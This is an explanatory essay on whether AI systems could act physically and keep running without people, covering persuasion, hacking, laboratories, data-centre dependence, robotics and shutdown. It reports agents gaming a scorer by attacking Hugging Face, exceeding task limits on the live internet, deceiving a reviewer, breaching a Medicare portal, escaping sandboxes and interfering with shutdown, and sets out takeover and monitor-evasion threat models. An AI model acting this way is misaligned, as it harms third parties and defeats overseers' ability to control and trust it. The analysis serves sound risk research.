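The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The participants were also paid, and most people don't spend 14 minutes reading long messages from a stranger. Giving another 15 pence to a children's charity is also a much smaller step than helping a machine to harm people.

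In any case, a harmful plan doesn't need to shift average opinion. It needs a few people to do particular things, without anyone raising the alarm. Suppose an AI system asks one person after another to help with something plainly criminal. Each person helps with probability *q*, reports the request with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. The chance of finding *k* helpers before anybody reports it is

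(*q* / (*q* + *r*))<sup>*k*</sup>.

If people are as likely to report an AI system's request as to help, the system has a one in two chance of finding one helper before anyone reports it, but less than a one in a thousand chance of finding ten. If the system is so persuasive that people are nine times as likely to help as to report it, the chance of finding ten rises to about 35%. A conspiracy with many knowing members is therefore fragile, but greater skill at persuasion could make it much less so. This calculation is simplified, because real people don't decide independently and one report may not be enough to stop a plan.

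The calculation doesn't apply to people who don't know what they are helping with and so have nothing to report, such as the person who delivered the beer.

### Breaking into computer systems

A program can also act through other computers by sending them code or commands. It may gain information, money or control of an account this way. If one of those computers controls machinery, the result can be physical. Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. However, people designed it for that purpose, and they knew a great deal about the plant.

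AI agents have attacked a real company without anybody telling them to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained data from it. OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until about a week later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

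METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They were not trying to damage the company. Many of them had been given problems that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. The museum's agent would have interfered with the staff for a similar reason.

The incident also bears on Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would work together. METR found that some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that started with the coordinator.

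OpenAI had not intended the agents to cooperate, but they had good reason to, since a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. The incident doesn't show that AI systems with different tasks, from different companies, would side with one another against people. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

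The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven different models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

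In the most serious case, the agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused to approve it. AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused harm in the real world, but it warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the problem without going beyond its task. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than a fictional exercise. These are good reasons not to expect one in twelve ordinary uses of AI to end like this, but they make little difference to what the runs show about agents' abilities, because the people and organisations they targeted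 were real.

Neither incident involved physical destruction. The agents at OpenAI took data, and the most serious attempts in AISI's exercise failed. Wrecking a power station would be much harder, because operators may notice that something is wrong and can often use manual controls, and some safety devices work without any computer. People did something comparable at one plant with Stuxnet. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an AI system might not have to control a disaster from beginning to end, because one action could set off failures that spread on their own through systems that depend on each other. But they say that anyone who claims this has to specify the action, how the failures would spread, and why the barriers would not stop them.

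### Directing laboratories and factories

Laboratories and factories make substances and objects from instructions. A program can send those instructions to people or to machines, and the results so far have differed between the two.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

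On the main measure, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, a difference of one person means almost nothing. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because far fewer did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore combined the results from all five tasks after the trial, and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chances, but an improvement is more likely than not. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that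 the researchers tracked.

This supports the sceptic on hands-on skill. AI models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, but access to one didn't make beginners competent in the laboratory. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey some skills better than text, which fits the earlier point about sanding a table.

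But some of the failures were factual. The models often recommended the wrong materials, a mistake that a better model might not make. And more than half of the participants *without* AI learned to keep cells alive and growing, so some hands-on skills are evidently easier to learn without a mentor than the researchers had expected.

The trial tested only beginners and used models from mid-2025. There seems to be no similar trial with 2026 models. An AI system that could pay or persuade people would do better to recruit a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills, but a trained biologist is also much more likely to recognise what the work is for and therefore report it. The trial was easier than real life in one important respect, because the participants got a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find the materials themselves.

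An AI system can do some laboratory work by controlling equipment. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment in a system called Coscientist and asked it to carry out two well-known types of chemical reaction. The system looked up how to do them, wrote the code that controlled the equipment, and made the intended products. People still had to carry the plates of samples from one machine to another.

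In the same year, researchers in Berkeley described the A-Lab, in which robots mixed and heated powders and then analysed the results. They reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists who reviewed the data argued that none of these was a new material, and blamed some of the errors on poor automatic analysis. The physical work had gone better than the software's analysis, although one might expect a system without a body to have more trouble with the physical work.

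Automation therefore gets around the lack of manual skill, but only for procedures that the machines can carry out. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to AI models with tools that automate laboratory work. Somebody still has to build the laboratory, connect the AI system to it, stock it with materials and repair it. Factories are also limited by their equipment. A program that controlled a car plant might be able to ruin the cars, but it couldn't make the plant produce vaccines.

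These limits depend on what people decide to build and connect to AI systems. Karnofsky expects them to connect a lot of machinery, including robots and weapons, because it will be profitable. He thinks people will already have put the AI systems in charge of this machinery, so the systems won't have to seize it.

### Advising and commanding institutions

A program without a body can act through an institution, which already has staff, money, buildings and vehicles. The staff are used to acting on instructions they didn't write, so when a program supplies a recommendation, a database entry or an order, the result can be anything the institution is able to do. For example, when a police officer checks someone's identity and the computer shows an arrest warrant, the officer arrests them without having to be bribed or persuaded.

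Software far simpler than today's AI has had serious effects in this way. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases involving an accounting system called Horizon, which had shown shortfalls in their accounts that were often not real. Some of those convicted went to prison. Horizon had no intelligence or goals. Investigators, lawyers and judges took every step needed to convict people because they believed its figures.

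Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between recommending an action and carrying it out. If a program only recommends, somebody has a chance to review the recommendation first. An organisation that lets the program act directly gains speed but loses that chance for review. In practice the difference can be smaller, because a reviewer is a real safeguard only with enough information, competence and time, and the power to say no. Someone who approves 500 recommendations a day and has to explain every refusal to a manager is not much of a check on the program.

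This route fails when people stop trusting the program, or when an instruction is so strange that somebody questions it. An order to shut down every hospital in a country would get more scrutiny than a shortfall in a village post office. Courts, journalists and rival institutions can also expose what has gone wrong, though with Horizon this took many years. But staff do not always refuse terrible instructions, and history has many examples of officials who carried out such orders from other people.

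Researchers have studied this route much less than persuasion or hacking. Horizon shows that institutions will act on a computer's output even when doing so seriously harms innocent people. It doesn't show that an AI system could deliberately use an institution, over months or years, for a purpose that the staff would reject if they understood it. That would take long, open-ended judgment, which current systems are worst at.

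### Which routes are open now

AI agents have already paid people to do physical tasks and broken into other organisations' computers, and AI models have changed people's minds in conversation. So a program doesn't need a body to affect the physical world. But the physical results so far have been errands such as delivering beer. Nobody has seen an AI system recruit people for a seriously harmful project, or destroy equipment by breaking into the computers that control it. Both are plausible, because people have done both using only a computer.

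An AI system could also plausibly use an institution against its members' wishes, depending on how much authority people gave it. It would depend even more on people to direct laboratories, factories or weapons without human help, because they would first have to build automated versions and connect AI systems to them. An AI system might hasten this by giving people good commercial reasons to do it, or by getting into equipment connected for another purpose. It could use equipment with no connection to a computer only if a person operated it.

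A program can also combine these routes. Money from online work can pay for physical help, and a persuasive message can gain access to an account that would be hard to break into. This makes the program harder to block, because it may switch to another route when one is closed. However, a plan that needs several routes to work in sequence can fail at each one. If a plan has five necessary steps, and each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the plan works only about a third of the time. Killing everyone would probably take far more than five steps, and RAND researchers who worked through several extinction scenarios found that it would be immensely difficult.

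This evidence weakens the argument from dependence but does not refute it. People do decide whether to cooperate, but the approver in AISI's exercise could refuse only after noticing that something was wrong. A courier who delivers a parcel or a clerk who acts on a figure on a screen also decides whether to cooperate, but usually without knowing what purpose the work serves.

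## What AI needs from power stations, data centres and people to keep running

An AI system that can hire people and break into networks still stops when its computers do. The argument from dependence relies on this and on the fact that people keep the computers running. How long the computers would last without people depends on a long chain of machines and jobs. Some parts of that chain would fail within minutes, and others only after years.

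### From the model back to the mine

Developers run large models on accelerators, chips that do simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and a typical server holds eight of them. NVIDIA, which designs most of the world's AI chips, says its DGX B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, roughly the average use of a dozen American homes. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which fans, chillers and pumps have to carry out of the building.

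In November 2026 the largest known AI data centre by power was the site Amazon and Anthropic share in New Carlisle, Indiana. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the site's computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), compared with about 946 MW at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and about 824 MW at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company documents, and reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates exclude cooling, which together with other overheads adds roughly 20–40% at peak.

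Dividing a site's power by the draw of one server gives a rough idea of how much equipment it contains. For Colossus 2,

946,000 kW ÷ 14.3 kW ≈ 66,000 servers,

or about 530,000 GPUs. This is somewhat too high, because the servers that hold the GPUs don't use all of the power. Company figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) add up to at least 440,000 chips, in servers that draw about 830 MW.

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average draw of about 55,000 MW. The agency expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity demand. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. AI therefore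 accounts for a small but fast-growing share of demand on a power system that people run mainly for homes and factories.

Some developers would rather not wait for a grid connection. Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed AI sites plan to build and run their own off-grid supply. This would replace dependence on the grid with dependence on turbine mechanics and a gas pipeline.

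Chips have the longest supply chain. Miners dig up very pure quartz, other companies make silicon wafers, and factories etch circuits into the wafers with machines that take years to learn to run. Much of the purest quartz comes from around one small town in North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped the mines in 2024. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says each step depends on a few key organisations in different parts of the world, whose expertise others have found hard to copy.

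### What would stop first

Suppose all human work stopped tonight, but nobody damaged anything. Nobody has tried this, so we have to infer the order in which the parts would fail from what each one needs.

Without people, the electricity supply would probably fail first. People run the power plants, and a grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Automatic controls deal with small mismatches, but controllers often have to decide how to handle large ones. In February 2021, when cold weather shut down much of the generating capacity in Texas, controllers ordered blackouts across the state. The grid's operator later said the system had been less than five minutes from total collapse. Without controllers, a single large fault might black out a whole region, and nobody would be there to restart the grid.

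Fuel would run out even without such a fault. Coal stations would burn what was in their bunkers, and nobody would bring more from the yard. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more, but it normally shuts down when it loses its connection to a working grid. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries, so some of them might keep running for months. But a data centre usually gets its power from the grid as a whole, and most of the grid would probably be down within days.

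A data centre that loses grid power switches to batteries for a few minutes and then to diesel generators. Operators commonly store enough diesel for a day or two and rely on tankers to deliver more after that.

A site with its own gas turbines could survive a grid failure, but perhaps not for long. Its gas comes through pipelines from wells and processing plants that people run, and many of these facilities use electricity from the grid. In Texas, the blackouts cut power to some gas facilities, which left the power stations with even less fuel.

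Chillers and fans run on electricity, so cooling would fail when the power did. If cooling failed first, the chips would overheat within minutes and shut themselves down. Such failures are rare, at least while technicians are looking after the equipment. The cooling system caused two of the 678 interruptions to a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

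### How long the chips would last

Chips last much longer than fuel. If every chip has the same chance of failing each year, however old it is, the number still working after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>,

where *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number at the start and λ is the yearly failure rate. Half of them are left after 0.693/λ years.

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions in 54 days, and their main memory caused another 72. At that rate, about 9% of the GPUs would have a fault each year (λ ≈ 0.09), and half would be left after 7.7 years. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in Meta's later job, just under a third of them caused by GPUs and their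 memory. If each server holds eight GPUs, λ is about 0.033, and half would last 21 years.

These rates count faults that stopped a job, not dead chips, and a restart often clears a fault. *Leto* (2026) cites ByteDance data in which 22.7% of failures went away when engineers restarted training on the same hardware. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records ten GPU faults over 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer GPUs. For each fault, NVIDIA recommended a restart or a reset rather than a new chip.

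But chips wear out, and the formula doesn't account for this. The Titan supercomputer in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses records of 19,319 of its GPUs, about 22% of which had one of two serious kinds of fault in nearly seven years. Cold air entered each cabinet from below, and GPUs at the top failed sooner. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at the best-cooled group, more than 95% of which were still working after three years. After six years, the share still working ranged from over 90% in the best positions to little more than 60% in the worst.

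Some estimates of hardware lifespan are much lower. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If all of them were permanent, half the hardware would be gone in 14 to 35 months. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, partly because new chips make old ones uneconomic, which wouldn't matter to a system trying to survive on the chips it has. For physical wear, he relies on an unnamed architect at Google. Goedecke traces the same claim to a screenshot from an anonymous investor, and notes that Google says some of its own chips still run at full load after eight years.

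Servers fail more often than chips because they have many other parts. In the job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, or about 0.65 per server per year. Even if each of these interruptions had permanently disabled a server, about half the servers would still have been working after a year. A tank of diesel lasts a day or two, so chips are very unlikely to be the first limit on how long AI could keep running.

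Software already deals with most faults. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training, during which Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. But the software often works by moving a job to a spare machine, and people have to keep supplying spares. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs would lose about 20 servers an hour, and that 480 spares would be enough if people replaced each broken server within a day. If nobody replaced them, the spares would run out in 24 hours and the cluster would start to shrink.

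AI has begun to help with repairs too. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses broken machines at Google and has cut downtime on its GPU machines by 18.3%. A person still has to replace the broken part. At the site described in *SIGMA* (2025), automatic recovery from hardware failures rose from 43% of cases in March 2025 to 98% in July, but how long a server took to repair still depended mainly on when outside technicians could service it.

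A few machines might keep running much longer than the rest. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complains that it overlooks obvious ways for an AI system to reduce these problems. One way would be to need fewer machines and less power. A solar farm that produced 1 MW on average, with batteries for the night, could supply about 50 servers and their cooling. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept more than 800 servers in a sealed container on the seabed off Orkney, where no technician could reach them. They failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. They were not AI servers, and they got their electricity from the shore, but their low failure rate suggests that a small group of well-prepared machines could run unattended for years, though it would stop when its last working chip failed because it could not replace it.

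### AI that could do without people

To survive indefinitely, AI systems would have to make new hardware to replace what wears out. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, discussed when AI might become self-sufficient. She counts the chips, power supply, factories and robots as part of a self-sufficient AI population, along with the AI systems themselves.

If every human died, the AI systems might not have to build anything at first, because more efficient software would let more copies run on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, etch chips, and build power plants and other buildings. Cotra compares this constant upkeep to the way living bodies maintain themselves. Enactivists say a program in a data centre lacks this self-maintenance, so a self-sufficient AI population would meet much more of their description of a living thing than any single robot does.

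Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might know how to run a power plant and still not be self-sufficient, because people had never given it the robots to do so. Cotra doesn't expect the delay between having the ability and having the robots to last more than a couple of years, since companies would have strong reasons to automate their own production. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

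Cotra debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026). Lee thinks the chance of it happening within 20 years is below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's intuition comes largely from writing about robots. Six years earlier, he visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although he can't think of any hardware breakthrough they needed. He suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits slowed them down.

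Cotra, by contrast, expects AI to speed up its own progress. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that AI systems will learn to do AI research without people in the next couple of years, and that this research will eventually produce systems that need far less data to learn new skills, including mining and chip-making. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI will probably be better than the best human experts at every remote task in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two it might be able to produce more of itself without people.

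Much of the disagreement is therefore about AI research rather than robots. If Cotra is right about AI research, AI systems might solve in months the engineering problems that took people decades. Otherwise, Starship's progress is probably a better guide to how long they will take.

### Hands and touch

Companies already make humanoid robots. Cotra estimates output at thousands or tens of thousands, and she and Lee agree that the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, a better AI model could use bodies that companies already know how to build.

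Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. Robots are good at dancing, which is hard for people, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it, because that takes exactly the right force. The human hand manages this with a great many touch sensors and very precise movements.

Rodney Brooks makes the stronger claim that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record the touch signals people use to handle things, according to a summary by Asterisk's editor, Clara Collier. Developers trained language models on text that already existed, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel. The skin of a human palm and fingers has about 17,000 touch receptors. When the physiologist Roland Johansson numbed a person's fingertips, the person lit a match clumsily and took several times as long as before.

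The usual reply is that robots can use other senses. A self-driving car's cameras can't do everything a human eye does, but the car may also have radar and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. A robotic hand could similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. In Johansson's film, sight was a poor substitute for touch, but the person did light the match. A robot that took four times as long to make a repair might be a bad product but still good enough to keep a data centre running.

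Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs. That redesign would be a huge job, but it means robots may not need to match the human hand. Server parts, for example, are shaped for people to service, and engineers could design them for robots instead.

### Enough robots, working for long enough

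Self-sufficient AI would need a very large number of robots. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the necessary human abilities to somewhere between 100 million and a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair. Simple growth gives a similar answer. If factories make 10,000 robots this year and double their output every year, the total number made after *n* years is

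10,000 × (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1).

If output doubled every year, it would reach 100 million robots after a little over 13 years and a billion after nearly 17. If it tripled every year, it would reach 100 million in about nine. Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore requires faster growth than doubling, fewer robots, or some other route. She and Lee agree that one can extrapolate a production trend once it has clearly begun, but they disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as its beginning.

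The calculation assumes that no robots break. Lee asks about a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. A human body, with food and rest, works for decades and heals its own cuts.

Wear matters even more for physical self-replication, in which machines build more machines along with the chips and power supply they need. Suppose that the whole system makes *b* new robots a year for each robot it already has, and that a robot lasts *L* years. The number of robots grows only if

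*b* × *L* > 1.

If its robots last ten years, the system needs to make just over one new robot a year for every ten it has, but if they last only a week, it needs to make more than 52 a year for each one, and do all the mining and chip-making that this requires. Repairs would make the robots last longer, but robots would have to do the repairs and make the spare parts too. Programs are easier to replace, because copying one takes little time once there is hardware to run it on.

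### What chip workers know

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a certain fault. An AI system that had read every textbook would face much the same problem as the remaining humans. AI Impacts adds that even perfect robotic hands wouldn't give an AI system these skills, since most people have good hands and can't do the work either.

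Cotra gives two answers. AI systems may already have learned these tasks by then, because companies would profit from training them to do what the Taiwanese workers do. Or AI systems may become so good at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts the profit would be so large. A fab that replaced its workers would save their salaries, but it might not make chips much faster. He expects fabs have already automated most of the routine work and keep people for when something goes wrong. Collier points out that American attempts to build fabs have run into a shortage of trained workers, and Cotra says AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. If a lack of skilled people is holding back new fabs, machines with those skills would be worth a great deal.

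Cotra's second answer is less convincing for the period just after people had gone. Trial and error in a fab uses up wafers, chemicals and spare parts, and somebody has to make those too. Her first answer avoids this problem, because people would still be there while the AI systems were learning. People would also have plenty of evidence of what was happening. AI Impacts notes that it is much easier to tell whether an AI system can manufacture chips or maintain its own grid than whether it is deceiving anyone about its goals.

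### The last one per cent

Lee expects companies to keep using specialised machines with human helpers. For most jobs, a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do 90% of the task, with a person carrying parts to it. A company that has automated 95–99% of a job this way may find it cheaper to hire someone for the rest than to automate that too. Output could therefore grow enormously while people remained essential. Lee would watch humanoid robots for signs of change. If their numbers rise fast, and their cost and need for repairs fall, he will expect self-sufficient AI sooner.

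Cotra agrees that companies will automate some physical jobs with specialised machines. But she expects general-purpose robots to take over the harder ones, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing at around the same time from one broad dataset. This is her answer to Collier's question about all the obscure parts and materials that go into a chip factory, which nobody has much incentive to automate one by one. If robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would push back her forecast for this route.

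She also sees a route that needs neither humanoid robots nor chip factories, in which AI systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research that led to microscopic, partly biological machines. In her January post, she imagines AI running on machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

Bacteria build copies of themselves from what is around them, but that doesn't prove anyone can make something as small that does the same and runs an AI model. Nobody has come close. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably work something out, but thinks it might need a new kind of technology that took decades to develop. Cotra replies that it is hard to be confident that the probability is very low. Both positions are reasonable because the answer depends on what a superhuman researcher could discover,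 and the slow growth of robot factories is little evidence either way.

### How many people an AI population needs

AI will probably come to need fewer people long before it needs none. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra proposes measuring an industry's dependence on people by how far its output would fall if they stopped working in it. So far, output in every major industry would fall by 100%. Tractors have made farms far more productive, for example, but they would produce nothing without farmers. In her terms, an industry reaches *adequacy* when it could produce even a little without people, *parity* when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing the people would, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Adequacy in the production of AI itself would be a first, weak form of self-sufficiency.

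Cotra asks Lee to imagine an AI population with millions of robots that still depends on about a thousand humans without special training, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee thinks an AI system could run a society of willing humans this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs that robots can't finish are all over the world. For example, somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable.

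Cotra's own guess is that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't dispute it.

Keeping a few thousand people at work would be a different kind of problem from keeping millions at work. Tens of millions of workers live under many governments, work for many employers, and need farms, hospitals and schools, so keeping them at work means keeping a large part of civilisation going. A few thousand could live in one town, where somebody could pay, deceive or threaten all of them, and there might even be enough volunteers. Cotra says that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of defectors or coerced people becomes very important to any AI takeover scenario.

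Nobody has worked out the real number. Part of the difficulty, as Collier notes, is separating the production of AI from the rest of the economy. A copper mine supplies data centres and also houses, and the technician who replaces a server needs somebody to grow her food. If every worker needs the labour of half another person, who in turn needs half of another, then each worker in the chain represents

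1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

people. If the fraction is nine-tenths instead of a half, each represents ten. Two estimates could therefore differ by a factor of five even if their authors agreed completely about robots. The number also depends on how much AI there is to sustain, since far fewer people could look after a thousand servers with a stock of spare parts than could make next year's chips.

Cotra would like somebody to record what people and machines do at each step of the supply chain, from TSMC's fabs to the power stations, and track how the number of people changes. Even with that record, she expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could manage without them.

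## Whether people could switch a dangerous system off

AI systems can't yet keep themselves running, so the argument from dependence now rests mostly on its third premise, that people would notice a dangerous system and cut it off before the harm became permanent.

### The case for the off switch

The large data centres that run the most capable models are hard to hide, and each has an owner and a staff. A model may interfere with a shutdown command, as some did in Palisade Research's experiments, but it can't stop a technician from cutting the power at a circuit breaker.

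Developers have also stopped work when something alarmed them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing models. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models that summer and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

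In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their actions from its monitors.

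The pauses slowed OpenAI in a race with its rivals, so they are good evidence that a developer will not always carry on regardless. But they were an easy case, because OpenAI had already noticed the problem and was stopping its own models on its own machines.

In a harder case, people would have to notice that something was wrong, identify the system responsible, decide to stop it, have the authority to do so, reach every copy, and bear the cost. The first five of these take time. If *T* is the time from the start of the dangerous behaviour until the harm becomes permanent, people succeed only if

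*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>identify</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>authorise</sub> + *t*<sub>reach</sub> < *T*.

The formula is a little too strict, because people can begin one step before they finish another. They can isolate a suspicious data centre, for example, before they know what is wrong with it. The formula also leaves out the losses a shutdown would cause, but the prospect of large losses can make people take longer to decide.

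### Noticing

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Australia, which it was supposed to answer from published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. This was on 18 June in America and early on 19 June in Australia.

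OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, about 55 days later, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed the public tip address of the agency that runs the portal. The agency's staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a flaw. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

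OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records, so the delay did little harm in this case. But OpenAI discovered the breach only because the July attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review earlier activity. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

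Nobody would take 55 days to notice a failing power grid, so a sudden, violent attack would lose its secrecy almost at once. The Medicare case is more worrying as a guide to quiet activity, such as gathering money and access, that might come before an attack or make one unnecessary.

### Identifying the cause

People who notice the damage may still not know what caused it. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. In its email of 10 September, it said it had found no evidence that the model involved in the Medicare breach had accessed credentials (the passwords and keys that let someone into a system). But later that month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports.

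Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might handle a much worse case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise with 50 players in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers. They learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible.

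If China was responsible, the players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard.

In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems around the world. Many players thought it might now be nearly impossible to respond effectively.

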